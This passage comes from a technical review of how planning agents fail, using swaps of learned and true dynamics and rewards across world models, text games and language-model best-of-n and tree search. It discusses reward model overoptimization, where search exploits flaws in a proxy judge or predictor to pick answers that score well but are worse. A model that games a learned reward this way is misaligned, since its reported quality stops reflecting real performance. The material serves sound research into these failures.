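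But changing the search works too. When Gao's team kept the original cost and started the search from a similar demonstration instead of random actions, success on TwoRoom rose to 98.2%. A false low-cost region traps only a search that enters it, so a search with a good starting point can succeed despite a misleading cost. The failures on TwoRoom came from the combination of a misleading cost and a poor starting point, and correcting either one removes most of them.

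The evidence that the search is at fault is stronger on Cube. Starting the search from a demonstration raised success from 66.2% to 88.3%, while adding the second score to the cost raised it only to 76.8%. Gao's team also mixed one demonstrated plan with 256 noisy alternatives and ranked them all by the original cost, using learned prediction. The average of one divided by the demonstration's rank was 0.92, where 1 would mean that it always came first. So on Cube, the original cost is usually lower for a good plan than for the alternatives. However, these alternatives were random, whereas a full search also produces plans selected by the cost over many rounds, which are more likely to have a deceptively low cost.

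Doubling the number of search rounds from 30 to 60 did not help either. Gao's team tested this in three sets of 50 episodes, two on Cube and one on TwoRoom, and success changed by 0 to 2 points. The search could have already settled in the wrong place by round 30. Gao's theorem would also explain the plateaus, because a tiny chance is still tiny when doubled, so these results don't show which explanation is correct.

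*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) adds some evidence that a search of this size can be enough. A planner that ran its candidates in the real physics engine reached 100% on TwoRoom with 3,000 runs per plan, a third of LeWorldModel's budget, and 94% on Cube with about 800. That system uses the simulator's physical state instead of encoded images, and on Cube it chooses from a library of action sequences, so it differs from LeWorldModel in more than its dynamics.

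The test proposed earlier, with exact prediction and a true measure of progress, would also need to record the candidates from every round to settle the question on Cube. If working plans appear early and then vanish, the cost is the problem. If none appear even with a true measure, the search is too weak or starts in the wrong place. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* covers part of this by testing other replacement costs with learned prediction.

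### Comparing predicted and realised costs

To find the fault behind a single bad decision with less computation, a researcher can execute the agent's chosen plan and a better alternative from the same simulator state, then encode the final images. Each plan then has a predicted cost and a realised cost. If the worse plan has the lower realised cost, the cost function or the encoder is wrong. If the better plan has the lower realised cost but not the lower predicted cost, the predictor is wrong.

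*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this for failed LeWorldModel runs on Cube and found both faults. In one run, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from the goal, while another candidate from the same search brought it within 1.5 cm and succeeded. Computed on the real outcomes, the cost was 207 for the failed plan and 345 for the successful one, so exact prediction would not have corrected the choice.

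In the other run, the realised costs were 227 for the plan that failed and 81 for the one that worked. The predicted costs were 3 and 55, so the failed plan looked almost perfect and the planner chose it. Exact prediction would have put the two plans in the right order even with the original cost.

These examples show that the same model can have both faults on the same task, as the crossed experiment also indicates for Cube. They are hand-picked, so they do not measure how often each fault occurs.

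Zhang and Li applied the same idea to whole sets of candidates. They measured how much worse the top-ranked candidate was than the best one, on a scale where 0 means the top-ranked candidate is always the best and 1 means it is no better than a random choice. For JEPA-WM, a world model related to LeWorldModel, they ranked the candidates from the last round of a small search first by predicted outcomes and then by real ones, using the same measure of distance to the goal both times.

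| Task | Ranking by predicted outcomes | Ranking by real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (rolling a ball through a maze) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| PushT | 0.58 | 0.53 |

On PointMaze, replacing predicted outcomes with exact ones removed almost all of the error, so the error came mainly from the predictor. On PushT, the same change removed very little, so most of the error came from the distance between encoded images. The diagnosis may therefore differ between tasks, even with the same type of model and planner. These results cover only the final choice among candidates that the search had already gathered using the original score. Making the swap throughout the search would also have changed which candidates it produced.

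### When further optimisation improves only the prediction

Comparing the two costs during a search shows whether the planner has begun to exploit the predictor. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticJEPA* with H-JEPA, a three-level world model whose upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. The planner started from random plans and repeatedly adjusted their actions in the direction that lowered the predicted cost.

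Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost of a plan as

predicted cost = realised cost − optimism,

where optimism is the amount by which the predictor flatters the plan. A step that lowers the predicted cost must lower the realised cost, raise the optimism, or do some of both. The planner cannot tell which, because it sees only the left-hand side.

At 720 decision points, the researchers stopped the planner after different numbers of steps and executed the resulting plans. The first 10 steps reduced the realised cost from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted cost kept falling and the optimism grew from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first few steps, further optimisation mainly lowered the predicted cost and did little to lower the realised cost.

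Both costs measure the same distance to the same subgoal, so the growing gap between them comes from the predictor. This fault differs from the one on TwoRoom, where even exact predictions led the planner to the wrong place. The comparison does not test whether a smaller distance to the subgoal brings the robot closer to finishing the maze.

After long optimisation, the predictor also did no better than chance at choosing between the resulting plans. At 300 decision points, Liu and colleagues executed eight fully optimised plans and compared their real ranking with the predicted one. The average rank correlation was −0.03, and the predictor picked the best plan 12% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. For eight action sequences taken from recordings, the correlation was 0.41 and the predictor picked the best one 27% of the time. Both tests used the same predictor, but the search had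 already selected the optimised plans for their prediction errors.

Liu and colleagues therefore generate plans with a network trained on recordings. They let the planner refine each plan for only a few steps and penalise it for moving far from the original. Over 150 runs, success was 84.0% with no refinement, 94.7% with 2 steps, 91.3% with 10 and 90.7% with 20. The decline after the peak is only six runs, so it may be noise. The gain from the first two steps is less likely to be noise, and it matches the early fall in the realised cost.

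## Keeping the learned dynamics and correcting the reward

This experiment keeps the learned dynamics and replaces the learned reward or goal cost with a truer one, so it compares J(learned, learned, n) with J(learned, true, n). In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, for example, a shortest-path cost improved LeWorldModel's plans even when the model's predictions stayed the same. Researchers replace the reward less often than the dynamics, although it takes far less computation because the search doesn't have to run thousands of candidate plans in a simulator. The result can be harder to interpret, because the true reward is applied to predicted states rather than real ones.

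### Two replacement costs for the same model

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, tests two replacement cost functions on TwoRoom. Singh used a reproduction of LeWorldModel, kept its encoder, predictor and planner settings fixed, and tested each cost function on the same 50 problems.

The predictor seemed accurate enough. The planner looks 25 steps ahead, and on recorded clips the predictor's error after 25 steps was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps it was 19%.

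The original cost was again a good guide only near the goal. The average distance between two encoded images rose from 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart. It then stayed almost flat and dropped slightly beyond about 120 units. In 26 of the 37 failures with goals 100 steps away, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

For the first replacement, Singh fitted a linear formula to decode the dot's position from an encoded image. On new images, it was off by 1.7 units on average. The planner then scored each plan by the distance between the decoded final position and the decoded goal position.

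The second replacement is the learned cost described earlier, which estimates how many frames separate a state from the goal. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recording, without using positions.

| Goal cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall, relative to the same distance within a room | Success with goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
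| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned time separation | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The agent planned better with the time-based cost than with decoded position, even though the time-based cost measured straight-line distance less accurately. This is probably because good planning depends on the number of steps remaining, which straight-line distance only approximates when there is a wall in the way. For positions 40 to 60 units apart, the time-based cost averaged 35 steps within a room and 45 steps across the wall. Decoded position gives both pairs the same cost, so it can favour a spot right against the wall over one near the door.

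The evidence that both replacements beat the original cost is strong. Decoded position solved 31 problems that the original did not and failed on none that the original solved. The time-based cost solved 37 that the original did not and failed on one that the original solved. It is less certain that the two replacements differ, because decoded position solved 44 problems and the time-based cost solved 49. Even if the time-based cost solved everything that decoded position did, a 5–0 split would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Checking whether the six failures with decoded position ended against the wall would test the explanation directly.

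Singh also compared four trained versions of the model, all planning with the original cost. The version with the largest reported prediction error reached 80% of the distant goals, while the most accurate one reached 26%. The original cost tracked distance much better in the less accurate version. A version with an intermediate error reached only 14%, so success did not consistently fall as accuracy rose, although the paper describes the two as inversely ranked. With decoded position as the cost, the most accurate version reached 88%, the highest of the four.

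These results come from one simple environment and one training run per version. Singh also used a single search budget, so the experiment does not test whether more search does harm.

Two related studies also kept a world model frozen. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) changes the target that the planner compares its predictions with, and concludes that a planner can fail to reach distant goals because it aims at the wrong target. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, added a cost based on decoded states to LeWorldModel's original cost. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. But they also replaced the cross-entropy method with a gradient-based search that starts from a trained network's suggestion, so the gain does not measure the effect of the added cost alone.

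### A learned cost that failed on imagined states

The ranking of the two replacements reversed when Singh repeated the test with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers had released. The planner reached 14% of the distant goals with the original cost, 70% with decoded position and 34% with the time-based cost. The difference between the replacements was 18 problems out of 50, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

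Singh attributes the reversal to a mismatch between training and use. The time-based cost was trained on encodings of real images but had to score predicted encodings. The 74% rise in its error described earlier came from these released weights, and on their predictions the cost was off by an average of 18.0 frames. Decoded position is less sensitive because its formula is linear, so a small prediction error shifts the position proportionately, while a neural network's output can change much more abruptly outside its training data.

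This mismatch is only part of the explanation, because the 34% came from a version of the time-based cost that Singh had already trained on both real and predicted images. That training cut its error on predicted images to 8.2 frames. The agent had reached 98% of the goals in the first test, even though the corresponding error there was larger, at 12.9 frames.

The remaining failures may come from the search. Singh generated the predicted images used in training from recorded actions, but the planner compares thousands of other action sequences and tends to choose those whose distance the cost badly underestimates. Measuring the cost's error on action sequences from the search would show whether this happened.

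Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, measured how the problem grows with search depth. Their robot arm learned to push a block using a reward network trained on demonstrations. They applied this network to real camera images and to the model's predictions for the same actions. One step ahead, the two rewards differed by 7% of the reward's usual variation within an episode. Seven steps ahead, the full length of a plan, they differed by 43%. Both rewards came from the same network, so the growing error came from the predicted states.

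### Why a perfect reward can fail

A true reward can have the same difficulty. In Talvitie's game Shooter, the exact scoring rule did worse than a fitted reward. A spaceship fires at three targets, and the player loses 1 point per shot but earns 20 for a bullseye and 10 for any other hit. The shape of the explosion shows how many points the player has won.

Talvitie's learned dynamics predict each pixel from a small window of the previous screen. When the window is 7 pixels wide and 5 high, it doesn't include the bullet below a target for part of the explosion, so the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game. The exact scoring rule gives this explosion no points because it doesn't match a real one. For planning, the useful score would be 20, because the same actions would have hit the bullseye in the real game.

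No amount of data from real screens can determine the right score for an impossible one. Two reward functions can both score every real screen correctly but give the malformed explosion different scores.

Talvitie therefore measures what the paper calls *hallucinated reward error*. The experimenter runs the same actions in the game and in the learned model, then compares the real reward at each step with the reward that the agent assigns to the model's state at that step. Under the same conditions as the two-part bound described earlier, the average error in a T-step predicted return is at most

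the sum over t = 1 to T of γᵗ⁻¹ × the average of |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|,

where sₜ is the real state, zₜ is the model's state after the same actions, R is the true reward and R̂ is the reward the agent uses in planning. Suppose the bullet hits the bullseye on the second step and γ is 0.9. If the agent gives the malformed explosion no points, that step adds 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the error. If it gives 20 points, the step adds nothing, although the predicted screen is still wrong.

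The two-part bound adds a penalty for every wrong state, whatever reward the agent assigns to it. This bound has no separate term for the dynamics, and Talvitie proves that it is at least as tight as a version of the two-part bound. Under this bound, a model could predict states unrelated to the real ones and still have no error, as long as the predicted rewards were right. MuZero's training follows a similar principle, since it never checks the hidden state against the real game.

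The dynamics still matter because they limit how small the error can get. If a model predicts the same screen after every action, no reward function can distinguish a hit from a miss based on that screen.

The theorem also does not account for stronger search. Talvitie's planner tries each first action, follows it with 50 random rollouts of 20 steps, and picks the action with the best average. The bound covers the average error over such rollouts. The cross-entropy method instead looks for the highest-scoring sequence, which can have a large error even when the average error is small.

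### Fitting the reward to the model's mistakes

The theorem suggests training the reward model on states produced by the learned dynamics. The experimenter starts the real game and the dynamics model from the same state and runs the same actions in both. Each training example pairs the dynamics model's state, mistakes included, with the reward the real game gave at that step. A reward model trained on these examples can learn that a malformed explosion is worth 20 points. Talvitie repeats the process as the agent's plans change, collecting 500 rollouts each time and updating the dynamics model as well.

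The experiments compare three rewards: the exact scoring rule, a reward model trained on real screens, and one trained on screens predicted by the learned model. Talvitie also trained the dynamics in two ways. The standard method trains the model to predict the next screen from a real one. The other trains it on its own predicted screens, so that it can recover from earlier mistakes.

With the 7-by-5 window, the exact scoring rule failed with both kinds of dynamics. The reward trained on real screens did better, but still poorly. When Talvitie combined the second kind of dynamics with the reward trained on the model's screens, the agent did about as well as one planning with a perfect model. The dynamics still drew the explosion incorrectly, but the agent could plan with them once the reward scored those flawed screens correctly.

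In another version, the bullseyes moved from side to side. The learned dynamics could not predict this movement because they used only the latest screen. The reward trained on predicted screens again worked best. With standard dynamics, it was the only reward of the three that let the agent do better than random play.

With the second kind of dynamics, a learned reward outperformed the exact rule even when the window was large enough for perfect predictions. These dynamics were trained on noisier data, so they still made some mistakes. The mistakes affected the learned reward less than the exact rule because the learned reward generalised to similar screens.

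A learned reward can also outperform the true one for a different reason. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in a learned model of battles from the video game StarCraft II. Agents trained with a reward learned from demonstrations averaged a return of 19.5, compared with 16.7 for agents trained with the game's own reward. On unfamiliar maps, the returns were 18.5 and 14.1.

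The game's reward counts damage and kills, so it gives little guidance about moves whose benefits come later. In one battle, the learned reward scored a wounded unit's retreat highly, while under the game's reward that move did not stand out. The learned reward may therefore have been easier to learn from even if the dynamics were accurate. These agents also acted without searching, so the result is weak evidence of how a planner would perform.

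### What a recovery or a failed recovery shows

If an agent recovers when a more accurate reward replaces the original, errors in the dynamics were not enough to cause the failure at that search budget. In Singh's first test, for example, the agent reached 98% success with the same predictions and a better cost function.

A replacement reward can rescue an agent by compensating for faulty dynamics, so a recovery does not always mean that the original reward was wrong about the real world. In Shooter, replacing the correct scoring rule with a fitted reward rescued the agent. Researchers can check whether the original reward was at fault by applying it to real outcomes. Singh did this and found that the original cost was a poor guide to distance even on encoded real images, so the cost was at fault regardless of the predictor.

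If the agent does not recover, its learned dynamics may be too inaccurate. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) gives good evidence of this in a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The agent's learned model predicts the block's physical position, so the planner can score plans with a known formula based on the distance between the block and the target. This formula applies to any position the model predicts, which avoids the problem of Shooter's malformed explosions.

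Pandya first trained the model on demonstrations alone. The agent covered an average of 72.1% of the target when it followed its policy without searching, but only 43.8% when it searched among 256 variations of the policy's plan. When Pandya added examples of what happens after altered actions, coverage with search rose to 78.4%, while coverage without search hardly changed. Pandya used the same cost formula throughout. The same planner reached 89.9% when it used the simulator instead of the improved model, so neither the formula nor the search caused most of the loss.

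Even the improved model overestimated how much progress the plans selected by the search would make. It predicted 10.9 pixels, but they made only 1.2. In a separate test, Pandya kept the learned model's proposed plans and used the simulator only to score the variations. This raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, deliberately produced the same kind of failure. Their planner balanced a pole on a cart using the exact simulator, and they added increasing amounts of noise to the simulator's predictions. The planner still had the exact state of the cart and pole, but its reward fell as the predictions became less accurate. They also found that LeWorldModel's predictions were too inaccurate for a planner to earn enough reward on three simple control tasks.

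If correcting the reward does not restore performance, that does not rule out the original reward as a cause of the failure, as the invented example shows. Nor does it show that the learned dynamics are useless for planning, since Shooter's exact reward rule failed with dynamics that worked well with a different reward.

If planning with the learned dynamics and the true reward fails, Talvitie's training method can help test whether the dynamics are still usable. The experimenter trains a new reward function on the model's predicted states, paired with the rewards that the same actions earn in the real environment. These examples should include plans that the search selects, as well as recorded or random actions. If the agent then recovers, the predictions contained enough information for planning, but the true reward function scored them incorrectly. If it still fails, the predictions may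 lack that information, the new reward function may not have learned to use it, or the search may be too weak. Running the search with exact dynamics and the true reward would test the last possibility.

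## Language models: exact dynamics with a learned judge

When a language model writes answers to questions, researchers get true dynamics with a learned reward without extra work. The state is the text so far, and an action adds a word, a line or a whole reasoning step. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes the next state as the old text with the new piece joined to the end. No learned model is needed to predict that state, so faulty dynamics cannot be the cause when a search over answers goes wrong.

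The search still needs a judge, usually a second network trained to rate answers, called a reward model or verifier. Some tasks also have an exact checker, such as a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs tests on code.

The simplest search is *best-of-n*. The language model writes n independent answers, and the search returns the one the judge rates highest. With an exact checker, this succeeds whenever at least one of the n answers is right. That success rate is called pass@n, and it is J(true, true, n). The success rate with a reward model as the judge is J(true, learned, n). Pass@n can't fall as n grows, so if the success rate with the reward model falls, the learned judge is the cause.

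### A reward model as the gold standard

Many tasks, such as summarising a document, have no exact checker, and paying people to rate thousands of answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the gold model.

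The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(a − b d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy, and zero is the average score without selection.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection changes the distribution of answers. For each answer, divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that selection returns. In best-of-n, an answer that outscores a share u of the language model's answers becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

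KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the formula gives these values:

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, or about 147 answers. It then falls slowly because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Selection would stop being useful at d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

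Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They rule out independent, normally distributed noise as the sole cause of the fall and attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding extra length that no longer improves the answer.

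The artificial standard made it practical to score huge numbers of answers consistently, which human raters could not have done. But the gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a bad answer that it scores highly counts as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, the experiment can't detect it.

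*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect.

### Best-of-n against an exact checker

Problems with known answers remove the need for a gold model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment that changes only the judge. A language model with about a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers kept these answers fixed and randomly reversed some of an exact checker's verdicts.

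| Verdicts reversed | Success with best-of-32 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

At 50%, selection did no better than picking an answer at random. A checker that looked only at an answer's format did equally badly, at 21.3%.

These results measure the effect of the reward at a single search budget, so they don't show how it changes with more search. A simple calculation suggests that accuracy plateaus with this kind of error. Suppose the model gets a question right 1% of the time and the checker misjudges 10% of both right and wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts about 9 right ones and 99 wrong ones. A random pick from the accepted answers is then right about 8% of the time, and this rate stays the same if the model writes a million answers.

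When a judge gives graded scores, its picks can keep improving with more candidates and still fall further behind a perfect judge's picks. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, its picks achieved 50.2% of the gain that a perfect judge's picks would have achieved. In the theory behind the simulation, this share is one half for any number of candidates, so the shortfall grows as candidates are added, even though the picks never get worse.

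In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that with the smallest of their four reward models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell as n grew. When this model chose among 8,192 answers by the language model Phi-3-Mini, accuracy was 5.6% below the level without selection. The other three reward models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. The questions and the language model were the same, so the difference came from the reward model.

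The damage also depended on how the search used the scores. Huang and colleagues tried a more cautious rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer the language model rarely writes. With the same weak reward model, this rule gave accuracy 0.9% above the level without selection, a difference within the margin of error.

### Rising on average, falling on some problems

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used a stored set of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They drew n answers from a set, selected one with a reward model, and repeated this 1,000 times. The problems came from four benchmarks in mathematics, formal proof and programming.

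Pass@n rose quickly, but the reward models' picks often improved more slowly, levelled off or got worse. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the six reward models, first on all problems and then on those where the researchers found that more samples made results worse.

| Reward model | Problems | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 2,048 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | All | 32.6 | 35.1 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
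| Skywork 1.7B | Harmed | 15.8 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Skywork 8B | All | 33.5 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Skywork 8B | Harmed | 15.7 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| Allen Institute 8B | All | 31.5 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| Allen Institute 8B | Harmed | 19.0 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 5.7 |

The harmed problems must show a fall, because the researchers selected them for it. The table is more useful for showing where the fall begins and how far it goes. The final column needs care because a draw of 8,192 from a set of 10,000 answers usually includes some of the highest-scoring ones, so the result for each problem depends on whether those few happen to be right.

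Yano and colleagues explain the fall as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the averages matter most when n is small and the spreads matter most when n is large. When right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

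n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w are those of wrong answers.

For GSM8K answers by Llama 3 8B, the smaller Skywork model gave means of 4.2 and 1.1 and standard deviations of about 1.4 and 2.3. The formula then puts the crossover at about 280 answers for the Skywork model and about 18 for the Allen Institute model. This roughly fits the table, where the Skywork model's harmed problems peak at n = 256 and the Allen Institute model's are already declining after n = 32. The fit may be partly luck, because the formula is meant for a single problem and these figures are averages over one benchmark.

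In about 71% of the cases they examined, right answers had a higher mean and a smaller spread than wrong ones, which the theory associates with an eventual fall. More sampling doesn't necessarily hurt on 71% of problems in practice, because the crossover can come very late. It comes at about 66 million answers if the means differ by 3 and the standard deviations by 0.5.

Pass@n can be too high because practical checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more wrong ones on problems where the model had needed more attempts. If a checker accepts one of every 1,000 wrong answers and the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, about 10 of every 11 accepted answers are wrong. Some of the gap between a learned judge and an "exact" checker at very large budgets may therefore come from the checker's errors.

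### Searches that judge unfinished answers

A tree search compares partial answers and continues only the promising ones, so the judge also acts as a value function. It estimates whether an unfinished answer can still lead to the right result. A judge that rates each reasoning step is called a process reward model (PRM).

Cinquin and colleagues tested such searches with a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems. When the model wrote 8 complete answers, at least one was right 79.8% of the time (pass@8). The PRM's pick was right 72.7% of the time, 7 points lower, because the PRM did not always rank a right answer first. Tree search did no better, at 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search and 71.9% for the best version of beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step. A simpler search that always continued the highest-rated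 step levelled off, reaching 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20.

The PRM was also less reliable early in an answer. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, isolated the damage from discarding partial answers. They compared beam search with independent sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and counted a problem as solved if any final answer was right. The learned verifier therefore affected only which partial answers the search kept.

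On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one final answer. It was behind with 16 answers and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, search guided by a different kind of verifier fell behind at 4 answers and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The guided searches still solved more problems as the number of final answers grew, but they improved more slowly than independent sampling.

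Generating more candidates per step but keeping the same number of them did not solve more problems, and in some settings it solved fewer. Yu and colleagues examined the first step of the search with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one that could lead to a right answer, but the verifier's success rate at keeping such a candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. They identified these candidates by completing every candidate 4 or 16 times, so they will have missed some that rarely lead to a right answer.

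*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses why this happens. A search that keeps only the top-rated partial answer fails if a single dead end outscores every partial answer that could still succeed. Suppose one good candidate is truly worth 2, each dead end is worth 0, and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single dead end outscores the good candidate about 8% of the time, but with 15 dead ends the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Keeping k partial answers instead of one helps, because the search then fails only if at least k dead ends outscore the good candidate.

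Their remedy keeps partial answers that score highly and differ from one another. It improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, with the same language model and PRM.

*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) comes closest to running both cells over a range of budgets. The researchers ran a tree search from the same starting answers, guided by either the actual reward or a learned value function. Averaged over the benchmarks, the return of the chosen answers rose at all five budgets with both guides, by a total of 0.119 with the reward and 0.025 with the learned value function. On two benchmarks, a second measure of performance peaked before the largest budget with the learned value function but kept rising with the reward. The learned value function therefore mostly reduced the benefit of extra search, and extra search made performance worse only in some cases.

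### Text games, where the agent has to predict

The dynamics are no longer known once the text affects something outside itself. In a text game, the agent types an action such as "open cabinet 2" and the game returns a description of what happened. To compare actions before taking one, the agent has to predict that description.

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 274 household tasks in the game ALFWorld. At each step, the agent's policy proposed four actions. A world model predicted the game's reply to each one, and a learned value function, the critic, estimated the chance of eventual success from the resulting state. The agent took the action with the highest estimate. To swap in the true dynamics, the researchers tried each action in a copy of the game and gave the critic the true result.

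| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| First proposal | 54.4% |
| Most frequent of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predicted results | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true results | 70.4% |
| Critic, with the true reply but the old list of actions | 65.3% |
| Critic, with the true reply minus newly revealed objects | 59.1% |

Replacing predicted results with true ones raised the agent's score by 4 points, but prediction errors may not account for all of that difference because the swap changed two things at once. The state includes both the game's reply and a list of the actions currently available, which the game updates after every move. The world model predicts only the reply, so the researchers combined its prediction with the list from before the move. The true results came with the updated list.

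The test with the true reply and the old list separates these two effects. The agent completed 65.3% of tasks, 1.1 points fewer than with predicted replies and the same old list. That difference is well within the noise, so this comparison gives no evidence that errors in the predicted replies hurt performance. The apparent 4-point drop may come entirely from the outdated list. If so, training the world model to predict replies more accurately would gain little, but training it to predict the new list as well might help.

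True results can also reveal hidden facts, as the simulator did for MuZero in Ms. Pacman. The researchers opened a cabinet in a copy of the game, which let the critic see what was inside before the agent opened the real one. The world model predicted the game's reply exactly 99.7% of the time when the reply followed from what the agent had already seen, but 26% of the time when it revealed new objects.

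The world model's predictions about unseen objects still seem useful. Removing the newly revealed objects from the true replies reduced success to 59.1%, below the 66.4% with predicted replies, which include those predictions.

The critic could have been much better. Gao, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of actions available in the same state, played each action in a copy of the game and let the agent finish the game from there three times. In the 195 pairs where the success rates differed, the critic ranked the more successful action higher only 57% of the time, even though it was given the true result of each action. Three attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so some of the disagreement is noise. Choosing every action in the game by success rates from many such attempts would bring the experiment close to the both-true cell.

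They repeated the main swap on nine agents with more training. True results beat predicted ones every time, by 0.6 to 4.2 points (2.1 on average). They did not repeat the test with the old list of actions, so the same two explanations remain possible. The agents always compared four proposals and looked one step ahead, so the results don't show whether a larger search would have made errors in the critic or the world model more harmful.

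## Agents whose dynamics and reward cannot be separated

A component swap requires a part that the experimenter can replace separately. In some agents, the dynamics and the reward share a network, a hidden state or a single number. Other agents have no component for either.

Observing such an agent's behaviour is not enough to measure how much of its failure comes from its planner; that requires an intervention, such as a swap. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's shortfall into the loss that would remain if its planner used the true world and the extra loss caused by the learned model. It then constructs a family of worlds in which the total shortfall is always the same, say 1 point, but the planner's share ranges from 0 to 1. The worlds differ only in what follows actions the agent never takes, so recordings of its behaviour look the same in all of them. Any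 estimate of the planner's share from those recordings is therefore off by at least half a point, on average, in at least one of the worlds.

### One function for reward and next state

MuZero's dynamics function returns the reward and the next hidden state together, but an experimenter can still combine true dynamics with a learned reward. The real game supplies the next screens, the encoder turns them into a hidden state, and the dynamics function predicts the reward for the next action from that state.

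Learned dynamics with the true reward are harder to arrange. The game's scoring rule applies to positions on a board or screen, but MuZero's predicted states are lists of numbers, so the rule can't score them. Playing the same actions in the real game and copying its rewards doesn't solve this, because those rewards are for states produced by the true dynamics. Retraining only the reward output also changes the predicted states if the reward and state outputs share weights, so it doesn't isolate the reward either.

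### Hidden states with no true counterpart

The theory behind models like MuZero, whose hidden states need not match real ones, starts from one step of a value calculation. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the step is

(T_π v)(s) = the average of R(s, a) + γv(s′),

where π supplies the action a and the model supplies the next state s′. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if this step gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the set. Such models have a practical attraction. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes, a model of limited size can do better if it leaves out details that don't matter to the task.

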